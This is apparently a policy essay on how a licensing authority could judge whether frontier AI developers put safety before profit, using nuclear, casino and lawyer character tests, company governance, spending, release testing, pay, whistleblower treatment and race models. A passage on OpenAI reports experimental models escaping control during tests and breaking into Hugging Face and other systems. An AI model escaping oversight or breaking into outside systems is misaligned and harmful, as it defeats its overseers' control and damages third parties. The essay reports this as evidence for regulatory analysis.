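The company did well on honesty. Its safety report had described construction methods that Brown & Root did not always follow, but the board found that most of the statements were accurate when written and that the company hadn't known the rest were inaccurate. The NRC's inspector at the site called it "probably the most open licensee that I've ever dealt with".

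The board blamed the repeated violations and the harassment on inexperience, not bad character. It noted that the company had always given its quality programme at least the resources the programme's managers asked for, and that the programme had more staff than it should have needed. The company had also replaced Brown & Root with two more experienced firms, Bechtel and Ebasco. The board treated this as strong evidence of good character, though it acknowledged that improving quality control had not been the stated aim. It concluded that the company's character was good enough, but that its competence had been questionable and might have justified a refusal if the company had not made the changes.

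The board was generous, because although inexperience can explain why a company doesn't know how to fix a problem, Houston Lighting and Power had chosen a contractor with no nuclear experience for a nuclear plant. But the company also paid for more quality staff than it needed, which a company that cared only about money would be unlikely to do. The Texas utility commission, which had to rule on the company's request for higher electricity rates, was harsher and concluded in December 1982 that the company had mismanaged the project, according to Citizens Concerned About Nuclear Power's *Motion for New Contention*. This is compatible with the board's finding, because a company can mean well and still manage a project badly.

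### Whether a bad character can reform

The board also rejected the citizens' group's argument that a company's character hardly changes, so its past should decide the matter. It said that new managers, education and experience could all change a company's character, and that the board's job was to predict how the company would run the plant, not to punish it. But some very serious defects, such as deliberate dishonesty that management had condoned, might be impossible to correct without a radical change in who controlled the company, the board said.

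NRC appeal judges upheld this approach in February 1985. They distinguished the case from that of a radio broadcaster that had lost its licence after a long history of violations. The FCC had dismissed the broadcaster's reforms as "window dressing", and a court had agreed. The standard for refusing a nuclear plant a licence, however, was very high. The judges recalled their earlier ruling on the Byron plant in Illinois, which said that refusing a licence over quality control failures requires a finding that nobody can cure the failures, or overcome them well enough to establish that the plant is properly built. A licensing board had refused Byron a licence in January 1984, but the appeal judges sent the case back and the plant later got one.

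In 1980 the commissioners asked for an early decision in the South Texas case, but it stayed open because the board still had to consider a critical report on Brown & Root's designs and whether Houston Lighting and Power had passed it on promptly. In 1986 the board found the power company's character and competence adequate. Nobody appealed, according to the NRC's *In the Matter of Houston Lighting and Power Company, et al* (1986), and the first reactor received its operating licence in March 1988.

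### The safety culture statement

The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) contains the nearest thing to an official definition of putting safety first. It defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviour that result when leaders and staff commit "to emphasize safety over competing goals". It mentions production, schedule and cost among these goals.

The statement lists nine traits of a good safety culture:

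- Leaders show a commitment to safety in what they decide and do.
- The organisation finds problems promptly, evaluates them fully and fixes them.
- Everyone takes personal responsibility for safety.
- Planning and control of the work keep it safe.
- People look for chances to learn about safety and use them.
- Staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation.
- Communication keeps its focus on safety.
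- Trust and respect run through the organisation.
- People avoid complacency and question existing conditions.

The NRC explained that it cannot enforce its policy statement against a licence holder, that it did not develop the traits for use in inspections, and that it "will not monitor or trend values". It expects companies to do that themselves. The commissioners chose a statement over a regulation because they thought it was a better way to engage the industry. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complained that the agency had declared safety cultures to be "swell" without requiring anybody to have one.

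The NRC was right that values are hard to inspect. Almost any company could claim most of the nine traits, and an official would struggle to prove it wrong. But some of the traits leave evidence. Inspectors can find out whether an employee who raised a concern lost her job, or how long a known fault went without repair. The NRC partly accepts this in its statement, which says it can track a company's performance and treat it as a sign of possible weaknesses in its culture. The statement also warns that bonuses can work against safe decisions, and inspectors can easily read a company's bonus scheme.

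The NRC can, however, use such evidence indirectly. In 2006 it changed its oversight of reactors to address safety culture more fully, according to its web page *Safety Culture Policy Statement*. Inspectors assign many of their findings to an underlying cause, such as weak problem-solving, and look for patterns. In January 2026 the commissioners decided that inspectors should record these causes only by broad area, instead of by detailed aspects within each area, according to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

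Inspectors will also have less time to find problems. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that changes to the inspection programme reflect a cut in resources of about 38 percent for safety inspections and 50 percent for security inspections. The NRC (2026) attributed the changes to the industry's high levels of safety performance. That may justify fewer inspections of mature plants, but if regulators infer a company's priorities from its record, they will have less evidence to work with.

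### Gambling: Crown Resorts

Australian casino laws require a casino licence holder, and the people and companies closely associated with it, to be suitable. Officials consider repute, character, honesty and integrity, along with finances and business connections. Crown Resorts ran casinos in Melbourne and Perth and was building a third in Sydney. In 2018 the regulator in Victoria, where Melbourne is, found Crown suitable in one of its regular reviews.

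A year later, journalists reported that Crown had dealt with agents who brought wealthy gamblers from abroad and had links to organised crime, and that criminals were laundering money through its casinos. Crown's directors took out newspaper advertisements attacking the reports. The regulator in New South Wales, which had licensed the Sydney casino, appointed Patricia Bergin, a former judge, to investigate. She held public hearings and could compel witnesses and documents.

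Bergin's report, published in February 2021, found Crown unsuitable to hold a licence. The company had allowed money laundering through the bank accounts of two subsidiaries, worked with agents who had criminal links, and exposed its staff in China to the risk of arrest. Chinese police detained 19 of them in 2016. Bergin also found that the directors' advertisement was misleading.

Victoria then set up its own inquiry under Ray Finkelstein, another former judge. In October 2021 he also found Crown unsuitable and called its conduct disgraceful. The company had underpaid casino tax for years. Its staff had let people gamble for very long stretches without stepping in, even though the company boasted of having the world's best approach to problem gambling. Anyone who had judged Crown by its stated values on this point would have rated it highly.

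Even so, Finkelstein did not recommend cancelling the Melbourne licence immediately, because doing so would harm workers, suppliers and the state's economy. He proposed that a special manager oversee the casino for two years, with access to its records and the power to direct its board. Parliament agreed and reversed the usual burden of proof, so that the licence would end automatically unless the regulator was clearly satisfied that Crown had become suitable again.

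Sydney was different because the new casino had not yet opened for gambling. The hotel opened in December 2020, but the gaming floor stayed shut until August 2022, when it opened under a conditional licence. In March 2022, an inquiry in Western Australia also found Crown unsuitable, but let the Perth casino stay open under supervision while the company reformed.

Victoria raised its maximum fine from A$1 million to A$100 million, and in 2022 its regulator fined Crown A$80 million for disguising gambling payments as hotel charges and A$120 million for failing to protect gamblers. In 2023 a court approved another A$450 million penalty for breaking anti-money-laundering laws. By then most of the old directors and senior managers had left, and the investment firm Blackstone had bought the company. In 2024 the regulators in Victoria and New South Wales both found Crown suitable.

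A strict character test is of little use if the regulator relies on what the company chooses to show it. The legal test for suitability was much the same in 2018 and 2021, and much of the misconduct was already under way when the Victorian regulator approved the company. The later inquiries reached a different conclusion because journalists had raised specific allegations and lawyers could then question executives under oath, using the company's own emails.

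### What would carry over to AI developers

In all these industries, regulators judge companies mainly by their records. The South Texas board looked at performance instead of a list of virtues, and the inquiries into Crown compared the company's claims with its conduct. The only document that lists values, the NRC's statement, has no legal force. A developer's mission statement would therefore count for little under any of these tests.

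Authorities rarely refuse a large, established company outright, though the true rate is hard to measure because applicants who expect a refusal often withdraw first. In both Texas and Australia, the authority used the threat of refusal to get people in important jobs replaced, and then found the company fit. This could work on an AI developer too, unless a founder with a majority of the votes could block the changes.

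Refusing a licence would be even harder because there are so few frontier developers. The FCA can turn away one investment adviser among thousands with little effect on customers, but an AI licensing authority would be in much the same position as Victoria, which had a single casino operator.

AI developers' short records are a bigger obstacle. The South Texas board had six years of inspection reports to read. No public authority has inspected an AI developer in that way, so an authority that started in 2027 would have little beyond company documents, press reports and lawsuits. It could borrow the FCA's approach to new firms and look at the records of senior staff, many of whom have worked at more than one of the leading AI companies. It could also make a named manager answerable for each release, which requires no history.

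It would be dangerous to let AI companies use inexperience as an excuse, as in the Texas case. The board could call Houston Lighting and Power new to nuclear construction because Bechtel and other companies already had experience. Every frontier AI company is building systems that nobody has built before, so each could blame its failures on inexperience, and none could bring in an experienced contractor.

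Honesty with officials would be the easiest criterion to apply to AI developers. An authority could ask a developer for its test results, check a sample against the original data, and learn something about its honesty within months. This is worth doing, but it would not show that the developer puts safety first. Houston Lighting and Power was exceptionally open with its regulator during years when its quality inspectors faced harassment. An AI company could likewise be completely open about a risk it did not intend to reduce.

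Regulators must also decide what a company may do while they judge its fitness. The South Texas inquiry could take six years without endangering the public because the reactors were not yet running. AI developers already have products in use and can release a new model long before such an inquiry would end. An authority with doubts about a developer could let it keep operating under supervision, as in Melbourne, or block its next model until the doubts were settled, as New South Wales did with the gaming floor in Sydney.

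## Evidence that could show an AI developer's priorities

The leading AI companies have no inspection record, but their charters, budgets, launch dates, pay schemes and treatment of staff who object can provide evidence of their priorities. Some of this is already public, and a licensing authority could ask for the rest. However, a company that knew what officials would look for could tailor much of the evidence in advance.

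### Who can stop a release

An authority could ask for the company's charter, its shareholder agreements and the name of anyone who can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. It would be a bad sign if nobody had that power or if nobody was sure who did. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a ranking of nine developers, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

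OpenAI's corporate structure is more elaborate, partly because of charity law. The company began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of its business. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and California's supervises charitable assets held there, so both had a say. Under their pressure, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions.

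The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires the corporation's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is very close to a legal duty to put safety before profit.

Other conditions give people the means to enforce that duty. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair can't sit on the corporation's board but may attend all its meetings, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or of mission. Obsolete's *The End of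 OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former employee who had helped organise letters against the restructuring, called the duty on directors and the committee's powers "silver linings".

OpenAI could comply with all of this and still rush a launch. The duty covers only "safety and security issues", so someone has to decide whether a launch date is one. The mission is also broad enough for a director to argue sincerely that an early launch serves it. Only two of the nonprofit's directors have to stay off the corporation's board, so most of them can also sit on the board they supervise. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

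His objection suggests that officials should ask when the committee last used its power and what the company gave up as a result. They would have good reason to ask, because in November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor tests of its models that summer. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports the attorney general's account that experimental models escaped the company's control and broke into Hugging Face and other systems. OpenAI has since admitted to 79 more cases in which it lost control of a model or a model reached an outside network. The lawsuit doesn't establish what the committee knew, but a power to halt releases is of limited help if the damage happens during testing.

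### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects four of its seven directors. The trust is a small group of outsiders who are supposed to keep the company to its mission. When Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Those votes let them elect the other three directors.

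New shareholders therefore can't vote the board out for being too cautious. This matters because Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The same votes also protect the founders if they want to move too fast. Only the trust could then overrule them, mainly by choosing different directors.

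The trust's control over one of its four directors is also limited, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report. If the trust names that director, or removes him or her without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the decision to an employee vote. It is hard to predict how employees would vote, because many AI researchers care a great deal about safety but employees usually hold shares as well. At OpenAI in 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back within days of his dismissal.

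An authority would need to read Anthropic's trust agreement itself. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says the agreement was not public in early October 2026 and presumes that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, calls the trust opaque but reports that it can stop some company decisions.

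A company that wanted only the appearance of such a trust could appoint agreeable trustees or leave seats empty. Anthropic had one vacancy on its board and another among the trustees in October. A vacancy of a month or two is normal and is weak evidence about a company, but a seat that stayed empty for two years would be worth asking about.

### What the company spends on safety

Spending looks like a better test of a developer's priorities than corporate structure because it can be measured, and because safety work competes with everything else for money and computing power. The wording of spending commitments matters a great deal, as the best-known one shows.

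In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to Superalignment, a new team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported that month that the team never got close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but its report is consistent with Leike's public account.

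Even so, it would have been difficult to prove a breach. OpenAI had promised a share of the computing power it held in July 2023, which was a fixed amount. If its computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5 percent of the total three years later. OpenAI also hadn't said how it would spread the amount over the four years, so it could have delivered almost nothing by May 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule. A licence condition would have to specify what the percentage is a share of, over what period, and who measures it.

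In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use, so the amount would grow with the company. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. The one-third figure is a judgement about how much safety matters compared with capability, and nobody has shown that it would be enough or that a fifth would be too little.

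California may try to put such a share into law. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. It would cap the computing power that large developers use for recursive self-improvement. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses the bill, also lists minimum spending on safety and security among its provisions. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the reports. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could then require a minimum share of computing power for reducing risk, but only after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options.

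Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving developers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the bill may never take effect, since the legislature has yet to consider it and a draft federal law could override parts of it for three years.

The monthly reports would be useful even without a minimum, because officials could see whether a developer's safety work shrank in the months before a big launch. But both the reports and the minimum depend on a definition of safety work, and a lot of work makes a model both safer and more profitable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers worked on this method to make AI do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into products people would pay for. Good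 security keeps a dangerous model, which is also the company's most valuable asset, away from both criminals and rivals.

Suppose a developer uses 60 units of computing power to serve customers, 36 to make its models more capable and 4 for safety research. Safety gets 10 percent of the 40 units used for research. Of the 36 units, 8 go to training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which the company could truthfully start to call safety work. Safety's share would then rise to 30 percent, close to the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for, although the company would be using its computing power exactly as before.

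An authority could publish a list of what counts as safety spending. A company could still run expensive tests that nobody needs, and a developer that found a cheaper way to do the same safety research would look worse. Officials want to know how much a company spends on safety beyond what it would spend for business reasons alone, but company accounts don't show this. Very low safety spending would still be informative, since a company that warns of catastrophe and spends 1 percent on preventing it should explain why, but high spending would be much weaker evidence of a company's priorities.

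### What the company did when safety was expensive

To judge a developer's conduct, officials could ask for a file on each major release that gives the planned release date, when tests began and ended, what the safety staff recommended and who, if anyone, overruled them. The file would count against the developer if it showed that the developer set the launch date first and fitted the tests into the time left.

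Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4. In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing former and current employees, reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests of its successor, GPT-4o, into a single week to meet a launch date in May, and that staff had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An outsider can't tell who is right without the file on the release, because a week might have been enough if GPT-4o was not much more dangerous than GPT-4.

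Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) points out that Google had committed to publishing such information, and that without it the public couldn't know whether Google had done the tests. Google called the release experimental and published a card some weeks later. If a licence required complete tests before "release", companies would probably label many of their products experimental to avoid the requirement.

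Delays are also ambiguous evidence of a developer's priorities. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed a model that anyone would be able to download. The first time, Altman said the researchers had done something unexpected and amazing. The second time, he said the company needed more safety tests. Either delay could have been for safety or because the model wasn't good enough yet. If a regulator gave credit for delays, developers would have a reason to attribute every delay to safety.

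Published commitments give officials something firmer to check. Ayobami points to a footnote in a 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, under which the company might lower its safeguards if a rival reached or approached a dangerous level of capability without adequate ones. OpenAI added a similar provision that April, and said it would announce the change and first check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The Future of Life Institute reports that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

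These retreats look like what a profit-first company would do. The companies argue that if a careful developer stops alone, a careless one takes the lead and the public is no safer. The argument has some merit, but any developer could use it at any time to justify carrying on. One way to test it is to see whether the company supports a law that would make its rivals stop too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support of SB 27, said that companies largely neglect even basic safety practices because nobody has the time and they won't risk falling behind (White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, quotes him at more length). If he is right, a binding rule would show fairly quickly which companies had already wanted to be careful.

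Punishing broken pledges would also discourage companies from making them. A developer that never promised to pause has no promise to retreat from, so it would look more reliable than Anthropic on this measure. Officials could avoid this by setting minimum requirements for all developers and treating voluntary pledges as additional evidence.

### What the leaders earn, and for what

Pay is easier to inspect. An authority could ask for the employment contracts, share awards and bonus targets of everyone who helps decide on releases. An award that depends entirely on growth would be a bad sign. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved one for Elon Musk, who also founded xAI, with targets for market value, profit and the number of cars, robots and subscriptions. Tesla isn't a frontier developer, but an AI company could easily copy the design.

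After a government review board criticised its security culture in 2024, Microsoft made cybersecurity count for a third of the individual performance part of its senior leaders' bonuses. This gives them some reason to fix a weakness that no customer has noticed. But such bonuses are usually small compared with leaders' shareholdings. An executive with $1 billion in stock gains $100 million if a launch raises the price by 10 percent, and has little reason to delay it to protect a $2 million safety bonus. A board can also choose targets that are easy to meet, such as the number of staff who finish a training course. Officials would need to compare everything a leader stands to gain from a release, including through shares, with what the leader would lose if it went badly.

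### How the company treats people who object

Safety staff are the people most likely to know if their company ignores them. An authority could ask for exit agreements, legal settlements and a log of the concerns employees had raised and what happened to each. It would also want to interview former employees, and would need some power to protect them.

OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest case so far. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign although the shares were most of his family's wealth. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and his signature. OpenAI said it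 had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former staff from their promises.

Such a clause is unusually good evidence, because lawyers drafted it without time pressure and the company used it when it thought nobody outside would see it. But once officials start to read exit agreements, companies will remove such clauses. They could still put pressure on current and former employees in less formal ways. OpenAI's documents also let the company decide which former employees could take part in its share sales, which matters a great deal to someone whose savings are in stock with no public market. A manager can also give someone a bad reference or stop inviting them to meetings.

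Claims of retaliation are harder to judge because the two sides usually disagree about why the company acted. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Superalignment, said that OpenAI fired him in 2024 partly because he had sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. One such dispute proves little, but a company would find it hard to explain five in two years, all involving people who had recently raised a safety problem. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees who reveal evidence of critical risks or violations, according to the California State Senate. This should make such complaints easier to collect.

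The number of resignations is a poor measure of a developer's priorities, because a company that hires many worried researchers will lose more of them than one that hires none. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned, in part because of how dangerous the people building AI believe it could be. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that this added to alarm about AI while senators were negotiating a bill. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so few people there could resign in protest. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but the reviewers thought that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

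### An existing attempt to rank the companies

The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year, is the closest thing to a public fitness test for AI developers. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

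| Company | Overall grade | Score | Governance and accountability | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | No |
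| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The industry as a whole was weakest in "existential safety", which means readiness to keep control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

The four companies that didn't answer the survey, named in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took the bottom four places. The grades can't show whether these companies are less careful or only less willing to share information, which is the subject of the largest group of indicators (ten of the 37). An authority that could compel answers wouldn't have this problem.

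Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies like itself whose models anyone can download, since their customers can add their own safety controls. Axios also notes that several panel members have long worried about advanced AI. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a campaign group sponsoring SB 27. None of this makes the grades wrong, and experts usually have opinions about their subject. But a company that lost its licence on such grades would appeal, and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

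The Index also covers much more than priorities. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The scores don't reliably predict a company's conduct either. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with many outside testers. Within weeks, models that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, so the range of its tests was a poor guide to how securely it ran them.

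Using a ranking to license companies would also require a pass mark. Three of the nine companies would pass if it were a C, and none if it were a B. The experts weren't asked which grade is good enough to operate, and a licensing authority would have to defend that decision in court.

### How the criteria compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the cases above, assuming that the authority can demand documents and speak to staff in private.

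| Criterion | How easy it is to observe | How easy it is to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' legal duties and who appoints them | Easy: charters and shareholder agreements | Easy: appoint agreeable people, or treat a launch date as a business matter |
| Use of the power to stop a release | Moderate: minutes and internal messages | Fairly hard: a real halt costs money, though a company can stage a cheap one |
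| Share of spending or computing power | Moderate: needs fixed definitions and regular checks | Easy: relabel product work, or run needless tests |
| Tests finished before release | Easy if the company must log the dates | Moderate: shorten the tests, or call the release an experiment |
| Published commitments kept | Easy | Easy: promise very little |
| Leaders' pay and shares | Easy | Moderate: set soft targets beside large shareholdings |
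| Terms of exit agreements | Easy | Moderate: replace written threats with informal ones |
| Response to concerns raised by staff | Hard: needs interviews as well as records | Hard: many people would have to keep quiet |

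## How often a test of priorities would be wrong

Even with all of this evidence, a licensing authority would sometimes refuse a careful company and sometimes license one that puts profit first. Medical screening tests make the same two kinds of mistake, and the arithmetic doctors use for them shows how common each would be in licensing.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose 100 companies apply for licences, of which 40 are profit-first and 60 are safety-first. The authority's test flags 80 percent of the profit-first companies and 20 percent of the safety-first ones, and the authority refuses every flagged company.

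It therefore refuses 32 profit-first companies and 12 safety-first ones, so 27 percent of its refusals are mistakes. It licenses 56 companies, of which eight, or 14 percent, are profit-first, compared with 40 percent without the test.

Now suppose that companies learn what the authority likes to see, and the test catches only 40 percent of the profit-first ones. The authority refuses 16 profit-first companies and the same 12 safety-first companies, so 43 percent of refusals are mistakes, and those 12 still lose their business. Of the 72 licence holders, 24 are profit-first. That share, 33 percent, is not much better than the 40 percent that would result from licensing every company.

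| Per 100 applicants | Refused | Refusals that are mistakes | Licensed | Licence holders that are profit-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 profit-first; test flags 80% of them and 20% of the rest | 44 | 27% | 56 | 14% |
| The same, after companies learn to imitate (40% and 20%) | 28 | 43% | 72 | 33% |
| The same applicants, stricter test (95% and 50%) | 68 | 44% | 32 | 6% |
| Only 10 profit-first; original test | 26 | 69% | 74 | 3% |
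| 80 profit-first; original test | 68 | 6% | 32 | 50% |

The test is the same in the last two rows as in the first. If profit-first companies are rare, most refusals are mistakes, because the test wrongly fails a fifth of the 90 careful companies, and those 18 outnumber all the profit-first ones. If profit-first companies are common, they hold half the licences even though the test catches most of them. Nobody knows which row describes the AI industry.

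An authority could also require applicants to prove their good character, as American states do with people who want to become lawyers, according to *The Other Bar Hurdle* (2022). This would work like the stricter test in the third row, which keeps out six more profit-first companies than the original test but wrongly refuses 18 more applicants. Someone who thinks one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe might gladly accept that. The trade is defensible, but Congress should make it openly when it writes the burden of proof into law.

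States had also screened lawyers for character for generations, on what Levin (2014), in *The Folly of Expecting Evil*, called a "largely untested" premise. *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2018) tested it by comparing what 1,343 applicants in Connecticut had disclosed with their later disciplinary records. Some disclosures predicted discipline, but so weakly that officials would hardly have refused anyone because of them. The study may understate the link, since many lawyers who misbehave never face discipline.

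### Too few companies to check the test

Nobody could repeat the Connecticut study on frontier developers. One of the six companies that signed the September accord is the chip maker Nvidia, so an American authority might start with about five applicants. Suppose that two are profit-first and that the test is as accurate as in the first row. It would have a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of judging all five correctly, and a 49 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the three careful companies.

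The authority also couldn't find out whether its test was this good. Suppose the test flags both profit-first companies. A test with an 80 percent detection rate would do that 64 percent of the time, and one with a 40 percent rate would do it 16 percent of the time, so the result is only four times as likely with the better test. To estimate an 80 percent detection rate to within ten percentage points at 95 percent confidence, the authority would need about 60 companies that it already knew to be profit-first.

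The regulator wouldn't even know whether it had judged its five companies correctly. A company without a licence can't show that it would have behaved well, and a licence holder that secretly neglects safety looks the same to the regulator as one that doesn't.

If the authority counted releases instead of companies, five developers with ten releases each would give it 50 cases. These would help it check whether developers finish their tests before launch, but releases under the same chief executive are not independent evidence of a company's priorities.

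### When a costly requirement separates companies

The authority could set a requirement that only safety-first companies would be willing to meet, instead of trying to detect which applicants misrepresent their priorities. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which is about how employers can identify able workers when anyone can claim to be able. In Spence's model, education can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able workers can get it with less effort or money than others.

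For a licence, let V be what the licence is worth to a company. Let c_S be the cost of the requirement to a safety-first company and c_P the cost to a profit-first one. The requirement separates the two only if

c_S < V < c_P.

The safety-first company then meets the requirement and the profit-first company doesn't apply. If both costs are below V, both companies meet it and the authority learns nothing about either, which economists call pooling. If both costs are above V, neither company applies.

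The costs can differ because a safety-first company would do some of the work anyway. Suppose the authority demands three months of extra testing, and each month of unwanted delay costs a company $1 billion. A company that would have waited two months by choice loses $1 billion, while one that wanted to launch at once loses $3 billion. If the licence is worth $2 billion, only the first company gains by doing the testing to get it.

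A licence to build frontier AI is probably worth far more. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic advertised a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion before it listed its shares. That figure is a sales pitch, and it covers revenue that every seller would compete for, but 1 percent of it is still $300 billion. If a licence were worth that much, both companies would readily accept the three months. The requirement would have to cost the profit-first company more than $300 billion to keep it out, and at the same three-to-one ratio, it would cost the careful company more than $100 billion.

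More generally, if a profit-first company pays k times as much as a safety-first one, the requirement must cost the safety-first company more than V/k. No authority is likely to set such a price, and few careful start-ups could raise the money. The condition may be even harder to meet because a company that plans to take more risks for profit may expect to earn more from its licence.

Spence also distinguished signals, which an applicant can change, from indices, which it can't. A developer's record from before anyone proposed the test is close to an index, because the developer can rewrite its exit agreements today but can't change the ones it used in 2023. Old documents are therefore better evidence than new ones, though they become less relevant as managers leave.

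If every developer meets a requirement whatever its priorities (pooling), the effort is wasted unless the requirement has some other benefit. *Hidden Characteristics III*, a set of University of Michigan teaching notes, works through a case in which every designer meets an unproductive requirement and the most efficient level of the requirement is zero. But three more months of safety testing could find dangerous faults whoever does it, so requiring it might still be a good rule even if the authority learns nothing about developers' priorities.

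### Whether competition makes every company profit-first

So far the companies have come in two fixed types, but competition might make them all behave alike. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

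Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The quantity e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all the teams have chosen the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. Against this, it adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

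s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team takes a fifth of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 80 percent, even though all five would hate to cause one.

The five teams have identical preferences, so a consistent test would pass all of them or none. Officials who looked at precautions would refuse all five, but officials who interviewed the leaders might license all five, because each leader would sincerely describe how much everyone fears a disaster.

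But the result depends on e, which is close to what people mean by a company's priorities. If a company cares only about profit, a rival's success is nearly as bad for it as a disaster, so its e is near 1. If it wants AI to go well and doesn't much mind who builds it, its e is near 0. Five teams with an e of 0.2 would all take full precautions when μ = 1.

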